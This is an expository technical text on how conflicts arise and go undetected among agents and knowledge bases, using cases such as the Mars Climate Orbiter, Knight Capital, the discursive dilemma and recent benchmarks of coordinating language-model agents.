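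O'Leary suggests some simple tests for a mismatch, such as looking for words or variables that appear in only one knowledge base, or for variables that take different values in each. If the field has an established ontology, the tester can compare each knowledge base with it. Where the ontologies differ, a program called a broker can translate between them, although an error in a chain of translations may not show until a term has passed through several agents and come back to the first.

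Two knowledge bases can use different words for the same thing. Trice and Davis built a program called CARTER to help two experts merge their knowledge bases. It guesses whether two terms refer to the same thing by comparing their labels, the values they can take, and their position in the reasoning, meaning what the system infers them from and what it infers from them. In a sample session, one wine expert's knowledge base contained "wine-name" and the other's contained "wine-grape". The labels differed, but the terms had eight values in common and depended on three of the same attributes, so CARTER treated them as a match, which only the experts could confirm.

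*Heuristics for Reconciling Independent Knowledge Bases* reports a small trial of this approach on two knowledge bases that different people had built to help novice statisticians. The program found a significant number of the discrepancies between the two knowledge bases and helped the experts agree on a common version for one type of problem.

One term with two meanings is harder to catch because the labels match. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how the agency lost a spacecraft this way in September 1999. The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired its thrusters to take momentum out of them. Each firing also slightly changed the spacecraft's path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. The navigators' software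 used the file to estimate where the spacecraft was going.

The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected, because the orbiter's lopsided solar array made momentum build up faster. Over nine months the small errors added up. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometers above Mars at the closest point of its first orbit. NASA later put the actual altitude at 57 kilometers, well below the 80 kilometers that the orbiter could have survived.

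People made the decisions here, so these programs were not agents in the full sense, but two agents exchanging such a file would have had the same problem. Comparing the file with the specification would have revealed it, but comparing vocabularies would not, since both programs had a numeric field for the same quantity. According to NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers properly used that specification. Agreeing on an ontology is therefore not enough, because someone also has to check that each program follows it.

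The orbiter's onboard software used the correct units and regularly sent Earth its own figures for the velocity changes, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

### Copies that no longer match

Agents with the same job usually run copies of the same program, and when the program changes, someone has to update every copy. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a technician failed to update one of the eight copies.

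The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to SMARS, a program that ran on eight servers. SMARS took in customers' orders and, without human approval, sent smaller orders to the market until the customers' orders were filled. Its code still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A yes-or-no flag on an order used to switch Power Peg on.

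In July 2012, Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. The technician who installed the new code left out the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. From then on, a flag set to "yes" activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

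Power Peg also no longer stopped when an order was complete. It had once done so by counting the shares already traded, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and never retested the function. On August 1, the eighth server began to receive orders with the flag set, and it kept sending smaller orders without ever treating the original ones as filled. Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders that day, but in about 45 minutes they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. With a working counter, the mismatch would probably have cost far less, because Power Peg would have stopped once each order was filled.

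While the losses mounted, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. All eight servers now interpreted the flag in the same way, but incoming orders still used it in its new sense, so Power Peg started on those seven as well. Comparing the servers with each other would have caught the original mistake, but would have found nothing wrong after the removal.

Knight also had a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

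### Instructions that leave things unsaid

Language-model agents get much of their knowledge from instructions in ordinary language. If the instructions leave a choice open, each agent decides for itself, and two agents may decide differently.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that about 42% of these failures came from faults in specification and design, such as ambiguous roles. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. Unstated roles and assumptions account for only part of these totals, because the 42% also includes missing rules about when to stop and the 37% includes information that agents failed to pass on.

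*ToMAS* (2026), which also draws on Cemri and colleagues' work, notes that written role descriptions reduce design failures but that misalignment between agents persists. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite work by Acharya in which cooperating agents came to interpret even a shared objective inconsistently.

Such gaps are easier to measure in programming, because tests show whether two pieces of code work together. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked two agents that could not communicate to write different parts of the same class, a unit of code whose parts share stored data. One agent was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which are look-up tables. The experiment used 51 tasks, each described at four levels of detail, from full explanations with examples down to only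 the functions' names and inputs.

The combined code passed an average of 58% of the tests with the full description and 25% with the bare one. A description that named the data structure, for instance a certain list to add to, could override the agents' own preferences. When the instruction was only to "publish positions", the agents fell back on those preferences.

However, the score of a single agent that wrote the whole class also fell, from 89% to 56%, as the descriptions became less detailed. The pair scored about 30 percentage points lower than the single agent at every level of detail. Vague instructions therefore lowered both scores by a similar amount, and splitting the work lowered scores even when the instructions were full. Part of the gap arose because only the single agent could see the code that sets up the shared data. When the pair could see it too, they still scored 16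 points lower on average. Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that the planted preferences don't explain the gap. That goes too far, because the two agents still had opposite preferences in this comparison, and agents without them might lose much less.

The experiment also tested whether a third agent could repair the conflicts by merging the two pieces of code, which were written from bare descriptions. The merged code passed 53% of the tests, whether or not the agent had a list of the conflicts. When the agent had the full description and no list, the merged code passed 89%, as much as a single agent achieved from the start. The list showed the agent where the pieces disagreed but not which of them was right.

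*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents without planting any disagreement. In each of 652 tasks, two agents were given different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Letting the agents message each other reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what parameter values their code should use.

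In that study, Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent received its partner's plans but acted as if it hadn't. Another 32% involved broken promises. Only 26% were failures to communicate, so missing instructions were not the main cause. *CooperBench* prompted at least one proposed remedy, *AECP* (2026), a protocol that records what each agent has promised and checks its code against the record.

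Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test with newer models. Here each agent worked for a different person and initially saw only that person's request. In some tasks the obvious solutions clashed, although a joint solution existed. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. In other tasks, the two pieces of code had to exchange data in a common format. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates:

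| Set-up | Clashing solutions | Common format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with each given the other's request | 56% | 83% |

In both set-ups in the last two rows, the agents could ask each other anything, but they did far better when someone gave them the other request. These agents also had instructions to solve both problems together, so one of them may sometimes have done the whole job. Still, the result suggests that being able to ask is a poor substitute for a complete instruction, perhaps because an agent doesn't know what it is missing.

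In 53% of the failed common-format tasks, the two pieces of code merged without an error message but differed in a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. For example, one function might return a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary. Agents can be just as wrong about what their teammates can do, and testing each agent alone may miss that too.

### Whether one conflict suggests others

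O'Leary inferred that a system with one conflict may have other errors too. The inference has real force when the errors share a cause. Suppose a company has two equally large batches of rules. Its builders took one from an outdated manual, and 30% of those rules are wrong. In the other batch, 2% are wrong. Nobody remembers which is which, so a rule from either batch has a 16% chance of being wrong. An inspector now picks a rule at random and finds that it is wrong. The probability that it came from the outdated manual is

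$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.94$$

Finding one wrong rule raises the chance that the next rule from the same batch is also wrong to about 28%. If every rule instead had an independent 16% chance of being wrong, that chance would stay at 16%. A conflict between two rules is weaker evidence than a known error, because the inspector can't yet tell which rule, and so which batch, to suspect.

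The Mars orbiter is an example of errors with a shared cause. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the thruster files because the files had several format errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers took until April 1999 to fix these errors. Within a week, the navigators noticed that the files seemed to underestimate the effect of the firings. The format errors and the wrong units were in the same files and broke the same specification, and NASA found that the software's developers needed more training in following it. The format errors were therefore a good reason to check everything else in the files, including the units. After the loss, NASA's investigators applied the same reasoning to the Mars Polar Lander, which was then on its way to Mars, and recommended checking its units throughout and auditing all the data that the two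 teams exchanged.

Knight had an earlier warning too. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise ended, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for acting only to prevent that exact problem from recurring. In both 2011 and 2012, Knight lacked a reliable way to check that its live systems were using the right data and code. A broader review might have found that nobody double-checked new code.

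However, both examples come from disaster investigations, where investigators look hard for earlier errors. Conflicts that occur alone generally go unreported.

Chacón Sartori's experiment comes closer to a fair count because it includes the successes. Before anyone ran the two agents' code, a program checked it for structural conflicts. The code counted as failing if it passed fewer than half the tests. With bare descriptions, it failed in 29 of the 30 tasks where the program found a conflict, and in 14 of the 21 where it found none. With full descriptions, it failed in 10 of 23 tasks with a conflict and 8 of 28 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A conflict was a much better warning sign when the descriptions were bare. This only partly tests O'Leary's inference, because the conflict itself may have caused the failure, with no other error involved.

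With full descriptions, many of the conflicts were harmless, because two agents can store data differently internally and still produce compatible results. Experts from different schools of thought can also conflict without any mistake in the system. O'Leary points out that knowledge from different kinds of sources ought to differ, and that such differences may even indicate that a model is valid. When the surgeon and the chemotherapist recommend different treatments, that is a reason to ask more about the patient, not to suspect the surgeon's rules about anesthetics. Trice and Davis avoid this complication by assuming that both experts can solve the whole problem.

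Developers can tell the cases apart by asking the experts who supplied the conflicting rules whether they stand by them. If they all do, the disagreement is real and gives little reason to doubt the rest of the system. If one of them says the rule is not what they meant, the builder made a mistake, and everything else that builder took from the same expert needs checking.

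## Agents that are each consistent but cannot all be right

Most of the conflicts described so far are between two agents, so an inspector could find them by comparing the agents' records pair by pair. That method can fail when a conflict involves three agents or more. Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent believes that Monday's delivery arrived (*p*). The stock agent has a rule that if the delivery arrived, there are at least 100 units on the shelf (if *p* then *q*). The sales agent believes that there are fewer than 100 (not-*q*). There are four possible situations:

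| Delivery arrived? | At least 100 units? | Purchasing agent (*p*) | Stock agent (if *p* then *q*) | Sales agent (not-*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Wrong | Right | Right |

For any two of the agents, there is one of these situations in which both are right, but there is none in which all three are. At least one agent must be wrong, and as with a two-agent conflict, the conflict does not show which.

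Pooling the three statements in one knowledge base doesn't always expose the problem. List and Pettit (2002) point out in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that these statements pass a weak consistency test, which looks only for a statement together with its own negation. To detect the contradiction with not-*q*, a checker must also derive *q* from *p* and the rule.

*Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, by Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, gives an example of this problem in software documents. A library system's help manuals list what a "user" can do, while its requirements list what a "borrower" can do. If the lists differ, they conflict because a third document defines "user" and "borrower" as synonyms. Someone who compares only the manuals and the requirements has no reason to object to the difference.

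Nuseibeh and his co-authors also describe a problem with relying on proofs. A new statement can be compatible with each existing description on its own and still contradict all of them taken together. If engineers had already proved a safety property from those descriptions, the proof will still work, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof in classical logic. Repeating it won't show them that they can now prove the opposite too. In the warehouse, the delivery and the stock agent's rule together imply that there are at least 100 units, whatever the sales agent believes.

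### Majority votes that contradict each other

When a team votes to settle its disagreements, the result can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents vote on whether a product is in stock (*p*), whether the customer's credit is good (*q*), and whether both are true, in which case the warehouse should ship the order.

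| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's three answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because they accept *p* and accept *q* but reject "*p* and *q*". Agents 1 and 2 accept *p*, and agents 1 and 3 accept *q*. Only agent 1 accepts both, so "*p* and *q*" gets one vote out of three and is rejected.

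Legal scholars noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. In a case that List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant is liable if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Two of the three judges find the contract valid, two find a breach, and two find the defendant not liable. The verdict depends on whether the court counts votes on liability or on the two underlying issues. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of the three reasons for doing so has majority support, but none of the employees supports giving up the pay rise.

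The votes can happen at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority might well vote no. A team of agents that votes on one issue at a time also risks making inconsistent decisions, and may not notice until someone compares them.

This kind of inconsistency always involves at least three statements. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if majorities accepted two contradictory statements, some member would have accepted both, which a consistent agent can't do. Majorities of consistent agents can still accept three statements that are compatible in pairs but inconsistent together, such as *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*". Comparing the accepted statements two at a time would not reveal the inconsistency.

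List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They want the group's judgments to be consistent, to include everything that follows from them, and to be complete, meaning that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation. No procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that rational members might hold.
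- It gives all members equal weight.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, from the members' votes on that proposition alone.

The last condition is the most open to dispute. A team could drop it by voting only on *p* and *q* and deducing the rest, which gives a consistent answer. In the example, though, the warehouse would then ship an order that two of its three agents voted not to ship.

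Majority voting gives consistent judgments in some teams. It does so when an odd number of agents can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The middle agent is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that agent's and are just as consistent. Agents that differ only in how cautious they are might line up this way. The three agents in the table can't, because a different one is outvoted on each of the three propositions.

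An agent that votes alone on a proposition must be at one end of the line. Agent 3 is alone on *p*, agent 2 on *q* and agent 1 on "*p* and *q*", so no line can fit all three agents, because it would need three ends.

### Conversions that fail around a loop

Agents often record the same thing in different forms and convert between them. Heng gives the example of three agents that share one steel beam. The design agent records its length in meters, the fabrication agent in millimeters, and the cost agent in inches. Each converts its figure into the next agent's unit, and the cost agent converts back to meters for the design agent. An inch is 25.4 millimeters, but the fabrication agent divides by 25:

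1. The design agent converts 1 meter to 1,000 millimeters.
2. The fabrication agent divides 1,000 by 25 and gets 40 inches. The right figure is 39.37.
3. The cost agent multiplies 40 by 0.0254 and gets 1.016 meters.

The three factors should multiply to 1, which would bring the length back to where it started. Instead,

$$1000 \times \frac{1}{25} \times 0.0254 = 1.016$$

No single beam fits all three records. But 40 inches looks plausible for a beam about a meter long, and converting the length from one agent's units to another's and back may not reveal the error either. If both conversions use 25 millimeters to the inch, the cost agent's 40 inches become exactly 1,000 millimeters again. The error shows only when someone traces the length through all three agents and back to the first.

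Heng proves that a network of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when every loop leads back to the starting value. A large network can have an enormous number of loops, but a checker doesn't have to test each one. It can pick enough conversions to connect all the agents without forming a loop, use them to carry one value to every agent, and then test each conversion it left out. For the beam, it carries the length along two conversions and tests the third.

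In a trial on generated networks, Heng planted 600 errors, each switching one link from "same" to "opposite" or the reverse. Checking single links and pairs found none. Checking every loop of up to three links found 18%, and checking loops of up to six links found 66%. The shortcut found all 600, as the proof guarantees.

A loop can close even when its conversions are wrong. If the cost agent made the matching mistake and multiplied by 0.025, the beam's length would come back as exactly 1 meter, but the cost agent would have recorded it as 40 inches, which is 1.6 centimeters too long. When a loop doesn't close, the mismatch alone isn't enough to identify which conversion is wrong.

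### When comparing pairs is enough

If every agent's view is taken from the same global state, a complete description of the world, the views agree wherever they overlap. But views can also agree on every overlap when no single global state could have produced them all. Heng's condition for a coherent team is that views that agree on their overlaps always come from exactly one global state. The state must be unique because, by the observation-aliasing theorem, agents may be unable to choose a valid action if two states look the same to them.

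Whether pairwise checks can establish this depends partly on how thorough they are. A weak check tests only whether two agents could both be right, and it misses the conflict over Monday's delivery. In a stronger check, each agent in a pair strikes out any possibility that the other has ruled out for whatever they share, and all the pairs repeat this until nothing changes. The purchasing agent has ruled out that the delivery failed to arrive. Once the stock agent strikes that out too, its rule leaves only "at least 100 units", which the sales agent has ruled out. No possibility remains, so the stronger check finds the conflict.

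Checking each rule separately can still miss a conflict when the overlaps between agents form a loop. Suppose three agents for picking, packing and loading each work either mornings or afternoons. Picking and packing must share a shift, and so must packing and loading. Picking and loading must have different shifts, because both need the only forklift. Each rule by itself allows either shift for both of its agents, so the check eliminates no options. But the first two rules together put picking and loading on the same shift, which the third forbids.

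Without the third rule, the overlaps would form a chain, which is a simple kind of tree, and the stronger check is enough for any tree. We can start with any possibility that one agent leaves open and move outward, choosing a possibility that fits for each agent we reach. One always exists, because the check has already removed any possibility that has no match in a neighboring agent, and no path leads back to an agent whose value is already fixed. In a loop, the last agent has to fit two neighbors at once, and it may have no possibility that fits both.

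Database researchers proved the general result in the early 1980s, as Heng notes. If the overlaps form a tree, in a technical sense that also covers overlaps among more than two agents, pairwise agreement guarantees that all the agents' rules can hold at once. If the overlaps contain a cycle, some set of rules will agree in pairs but be unable to hold all at once, though not every set fails this way. If the warehouse bought a second forklift and put all three agents on the same shift, their rules would be consistent despite the cycle.

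A planner, a programmer and a tester form a tree when each passes work to the next. So does a team in which everyone reconciles only with a central agent, provided that agent holds all the shared information. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a cycle. Teams in a cycle can also expose the conflict by comparing decisions instead of possibilities, because once picking, packing and loading have each named a shift, at least one rule is visibly broken. According to Heng, agents more often exchange constraints, plans and ranges, so the conflict can stay hidden.

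Checking three rules at a time would catch the forklift problem, but it can miss a conflict among four agents. For example, four agents could form a ring in which three pairs of neighbors must work the same shift and the fourth pair must work different shifts. Any three of these rules can hold together, but all four can't. However many rules are checked at a time, a longer ring can contain a conflict that the check misses, and the computation needed grows quickly as the groups get larger.

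Some kinds of information are much easier to check. If every agent gives a range for the same number, even the weak pairwise check is enough. Suppose one agent puts the stock at 30 to 60 units, another at 50 to 100, and a third at 40 to 55. The highest lower limit is 50 and the lowest upper limit is 55, so every number from 50 to 55 lies in all three ranges. This works for any number of agents, because if every two ranges overlap, the highest lower limit can't exceed the lowest upper limit.

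### Hidden collisions between ontologies

Conflicts that run around a loop also occur in data not designed to contain them. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative compares programs that match terms across ontologies. In one test, the programs take seven ontologies about academic conferences, two at a time, and list which terms mean the same. Heng followed these matches from ontology to ontology and back to the first. Sometimes a chain that started at one term ended at a different term in the same ontology, so the matches together equated two things the ontology keeps apart. In 2025, five programs produced matches that merged "Author" with "Author of paper" in this way, although every list of matches between two ontologies looked fine.

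Heng examined 45 complete networks of links that matching programs produced between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 23 contained at least one collision that no pairwise check could reveal. So did five of the seven networks from 2025, and checking three ontologies at a time would have caught 78% of those collisions.

These collisions don't prove that a link is wrong, because they count as conflicts only on the assumption that an ontology never has two names for the same thing. Still, the links involved seem to be worse than average. In 2025, 42% of them were missing from a reference list of correct matches, compared with 27% of other links, though the list is incomplete and some of the missing links may be right. The figure of 23 out of 45 counts whole networks, each covering 21 pairs of ontologies, and a single bad chain is enough to put a network among the 23.

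Heng then had language-model agents choose which links to keep. The 40 tasks came from the same data, and each contained a conflict that could not be found by checking any one pair of ontologies. In one set-up, a single agent saw all the proposed links. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies, and a program merged the results. The last column gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when agents keep correct links and drop wrong ones.

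| Set-up | Tasks with a hidden collision left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| One agent per pair, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The pairwise check found nothing. The network check found all nine collisions and raised no false alarms in 20 further tasks without a conflict. In the other 31 of the 40 tasks with a conflict, at least one agent had rejected a link in each bad chain on the link's own merits, so the agents broke the chains without seeing them. Heng chose tasks that contained a conflict, so 9 out of 40 does not estimate how often such collisions occur in ordinary work.

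The last score is lower because the repair did some damage. The program reported each bad chain to every agent responsible for part of it, and each agent dropped its own link, unable to tell that the others were doing the same. Together they removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, when removing one well-chosen link per conflict would have been enough.

### Correct programs on either side of a threshold

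In all the conflicts above, at least one belief, rule or conversion has to be wrong. Programs can also produce incompatible results when none of them is faulty. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) found this in systems that run several versions of a program, written independently from one specification, and compare their outputs so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one.

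Suppose three versions of a program control a cold store and receive identical sensor readings. Under the specification, they should start a backup cooler if the average temperature is above 5°C. Otherwise, they should open the vents if the average humidity is above 80%, and do nothing if it isn't. Computers store each value with a limited number of digits, so versions that add the same readings in a different order can get slightly different averages.

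| | Temperature | Humidity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5.000001 | Not needed | Start the cooler |
| Version 2 | 4.999999 | 80.000001 | Open the vents |
| Version 3 | 4.999998 | 79.999999 | Do nothing |

Any of these actions would probably be acceptable, since the readings are so close to the limits. But the voting program receives three different answers and has no majority to follow. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on fault-tolerant software, traces the problem to the specification, which doesn't and probably couldn't define every intermediate result to the last digit.

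Rounding only moves the point at which the versions can disagree from 5 to 5.05. If they round to one decimal place, all three temperatures become 5.0 and none is above the limit. But 5.049999 rounds to 5.0 and 5.050001 rounds to 5.1, so two versions with those figures would still disagree.

A cleverer formula cannot help if each version has to apply it alone. A formula that always gave the same result for two neighboring whole numbers would give the same result for 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on, and therefore for every number. It would turn every temperature into the same figure, so it would be useless for controlling a cooler.

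The textbook chapter describes it as impractical to have the versions agree on a temperature before comparing it with the limit. A more practical remedy is for each version to attach a warning to its result when a value was too close to a limit, so that the voting program can ignore that result. Ignoring results leaves fewer versions to outvote a faulty one. In the cold store, all three versions would attach a warning, so the voting program would ignore every result.

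How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the versions store. If they use only current readings, it should end as soon as the temperature moves away from 5°C. An aircraft's control program may store a flight mode that depends on height, and two versions can enter different modes near the boundary. They will agree again once they have rechecked the height. The worst case is when a version never rechecks a decision. If one version marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while another keeps using it, their outputs may differ indefinitely. Several experiments with such systems have encountered the problem, but there is no general way to estimate how often it will occur.

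### Default rules that block each other

Agents can also diverge with identical facts, identical rules and no arithmetic at all, if their rules allow exceptions. A default rule applies unless the agent knows something that contradicts its conclusion. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In the default logic that Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, the two rules look like this:

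$$\frac{\mathrm{Quaker}(x) : \mathrm{Pacifist}(x)}{\mathrm{Pacifist}(x)} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Republican}(x) : \neg\mathrm{Pacifist}(x)}{\neg\mathrm{Pacifist}(x)}$$

The first rule means that if *x* is a Quaker, and it is consistent to suppose that *x* is a pacifist, an agent may conclude that *x* is a pacifist. An agent that applies this rule first concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the second rule. An agent that applies the second rule first reaches the opposite conclusion, which blocks the first. Each ends up with a consistent set of beliefs, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

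The warehouse might have one default rule that regular customers can pay after delivery and another that orders for more than 50 units need payment in advance. When a regular customer orders 60 units, the sales agent applies the customer rule first and promises delivery before payment. The stock agent applies the order-size rule first and holds the goods until the customer pays. An inspector who compared their facts and rules would find no difference, because the agents differ only in the order they apply the rules.

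A cautious agent could refuse to draw either conclusion. If both agents did this, they would no longer disagree, but the customer would still have no answer. Developers can instead rank the rules. Sometimes the ranking is obvious, as when a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds in general, because all penguins are birds. But neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other, and the same is true of regular customers' orders and large orders. Someone at the company therefore has to decide which order rule takes priority, and every agent has to use the same ranking.

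## How conflicts are lost when agents report to each other

An agent can notice a conflict only if both contradictory statements reach it. In a team, that depends on what the other agents report. Suppose the warehouse adds a lead agent that writes a weekly summary for the manager, and two workers that read the records for it. One worker reports that the shelf records show 40 units of a product. The other finds 100 in the sales records but reports only that sales are steady. The lead receives only one figure, so the conflict is lost, even though neither worker wrote anything false.

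The second worker had no particular reason to mention the 100, because the number looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know about the 40. Every summary leaves things out, and a worker that sees only part of the records can't tell which omissions will matter.

### Contradictory figures in a document review

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often this happens. They took 11 tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, in which agents read the documents behind a business deal and write a report on the warning signs. In each task they picked numbers that appeared in several places, such as a company's annual revenue, and changed them in only some of those places, creating 73 conflicts in total. The agents received their normal instructions, with no hint of the changes.

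Zhang and colleagues compared three set-ups:

- One agent read the documents and wrote the report.
- Delegation was optional. A lead could create workers, but it could also read documents itself.
- Delegation was required. Each worker read its own share of the documents, and the lead combined their findings without opening any document.

Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice in each set-up on comparable budgets, which gave 438 chances per set-up to catch a conflict. The first four rows of the table show how often both contradictory figures were present at each stage. The last row shows how often the final report correctly pointed out the conflict.

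| Stage | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that any agent read | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers' reports | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Everything the lead saw | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Conflict pointed out | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents read both figures much more often than a single agent did, but they caught fewer conflicts. Most of the loss came when the workers reported to the lead. The workers had collectively read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of them (35.2%). In all 58 conflicts that these teams caught, both figures had reached the lead.

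It made a large difference whether the same worker had read both figures. The next table compares the teams with the single agent on the same cases:

| Who read the two figures | Cases | Caught with required delegation | Caught by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same worker | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

When two workers had each read one of the conflicting figures, they left out at least one in 73% of cases. A worker that had read both left out at least one about half the time. When both figures reached the lead, the final report pointed out the conflict in 72% of cases if they came from one worker, but in only 17% (6 of 35) if they came in separate reports. This is probably because a worker that reports both figures has often already noticed the disagreement and says so, whereas the lead has to spot a disagreement between two reports itself.

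The comparison with the single agent favours the teams because it covers only cases where the team had read both figures, while the single agent may have missed one. This makes the teams' poor results on split pairs more striking. Split pairs may have been harder to catch, since the figures were not assigned to workers at random, but the single agent did nearly as well on them as on other pairs.

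All three models did best when delegation was optional, though they used it differently. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases, so the leads evidently did most of the useful reading themselves. Haiku created workers every time and caught 30% of the conflicts, compared with 16% when it worked alone. It had more room to improve with help, because alone it read both figures in only 21% of cases. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to let workers' reading overlap and to let the lead open the documents.

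The drop in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is weak evidence by itself, since it amounts to 13 cases from only 11 tasks, and Haiku's score rose slightly. The loss between reading and reporting is much larger and occurred with all three models. Required delegation also combined three changes (compulsory workers, divided documents and a lead that couldn't read them), so the experiment doesn't show which did the most harm. The models were small, and planted numbers may be easier or harder to catch than natural contradictions. Another model graded the reports, and a manual check found three passes awarded for pointing out a different discrepancy.

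Conflicts also disappear without handoffs. The single agent had no other agent to report to, yet it pointed out only about a third as many conflicts as it had read both sides of.

### Facts that stay private in a discussion

A conversation gives agents more chances to bring up the deciding facts than a single report does, but they often still fail to. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with the hidden profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced for human groups in 1985. In this task, the facts that everyone has favor a wrong option. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and the right option becomes clear only when the group puts these facts together. The members don't know that their information differs.

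In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which leaves only the driveway. Each leader has one more fact:

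1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill. No single private fact contradicts the belief that the bridge will stay open, so the conflict appears only when someone combines several statements, as with the three warehouse agents and Monday's delivery.

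The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time before discussion, when each had only its own facts. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67%, but this was 31 points below its score with all the facts.

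People have the same trouble. In 24 groups of four working on three of the tasks, 12.5% of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks rose from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% when it had all the facts.

Li and colleagues then used 18 tasks to look for the cause. When they added everything each agent knew to its first message, GPT-4.1's score rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could therefore reason well enough once they had the facts. An extra agent that summarized the discussion after each round helped much less, raising the scores to 24% and 71%, since a summary can't include what nobody has mentioned.

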